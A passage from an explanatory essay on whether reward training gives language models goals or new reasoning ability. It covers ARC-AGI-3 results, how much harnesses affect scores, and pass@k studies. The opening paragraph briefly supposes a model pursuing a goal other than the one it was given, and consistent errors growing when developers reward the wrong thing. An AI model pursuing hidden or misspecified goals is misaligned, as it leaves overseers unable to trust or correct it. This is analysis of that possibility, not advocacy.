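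All these tasks had a right answer the experimenters knew, because bias is defined relative to one. The method can show that a model fails erratically at the goal it was given, but it was not designed to find a different goal the model might be pursuing. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

### Discovering the goal of a game

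Models with much more reward training have since improved at tasks that require exploration. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to act, watch what happens, work out what counts as winning and then win. It therefore tests the search for information that Gemma2 neglected. Because nobody states the problem beforehand, it also tests part of what Weinbaum and Veitas say most definitions of intelligence leave out.

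People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent at the March 2026 release. It reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

A harness is the program around a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness writes the model's prompts, runs tools, tracks the state of the task and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model has in view, 37 points more than it scored with a different harness on the same day. The difference came from the surrounding program, so neither score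 measures the network alone, and some of the system's effectiveness as an agent comes from ordinary code.

The rise in scores since March makes it hard to maintain that language models cannot explore or find out what a task requires. It is also some evidence that capability and the effective pursuit of goals can rise together. But finding a game's goal is a matter of knowledge, and a spectator could do it by watching somebody else play. The system then pursues that goal because its instructions and training lead it to, much as Laplane's patients took on a task when somebody gave them one. The scores also compare finished systems, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from reward, better prediction or the harness.

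### Whether reward adds intelligence or draws it out

Hägele and colleagues compared stages of training by plotting accuracy against model size for Qwen3 base models, versions tuned to follow instructions, and versions trained by reward to reason before answering. Accuracy rose more steeply with size in the reasoning versions, and they suggest that reward training multiplies the benefit of a larger model. If so, reward training helps a model make better use of what it learned from prediction, because a fixed addition would have raised accuracy equally at every size.

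However, the comparison changes both reward training and written reasoning at once. The reasoning models wrote out their thoughts, while Hägele and colleagues read the other models' answers directly from the probabilities, giving them no chance to reason first. In the button experiments, the smallest Gemma2 model did only about as well with reward training but no written reasoning as it did with written reasoning but no reward training.

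A fairer test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has about a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 200. If reward training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, that is a large improvement for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model could already produce the solution. If the rewarded model finds a solution that the base model never finds in any number of attempts, reward training has probably added something.

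Yang Yue and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Reward-trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. This suggests that reward had mostly made good answers more frequent. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model by reward for longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model never solved, even with many attempts.

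These findings are compatible, since short reward training might draw out existing abilities and longer training might build new ones. The test can also count lucky guesses as successes. A program guessing at random among 1,000 possible answers has about a 63 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts, so researchers have to check the reasoning as well as the answer. A model that produces a good solution once in 200 attempts may also be unable to tell it from the bad ones. If reward training teaches the model to recognise its best attempts, that is arguably a gain in understanding.

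In practice, training a language model with rewards depends heavily on first training it to predict text. An untrained network that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Training in prediction makes good answers common enough for the network to learn from rewards.

Developers can also train a new network to predict the solutions that a rewarded network has written. If the new network solved unfamiliar problems as well as the rewarded one, it would have gained that ability without being rewarded for solving problems itself. Its ability would still depend partly on the first network's reward, which would support a version of the origin claim. The new network might still have a goal, because in learning to predict the work of a system that persists until it finds an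 answer, it might have learned to persist too.
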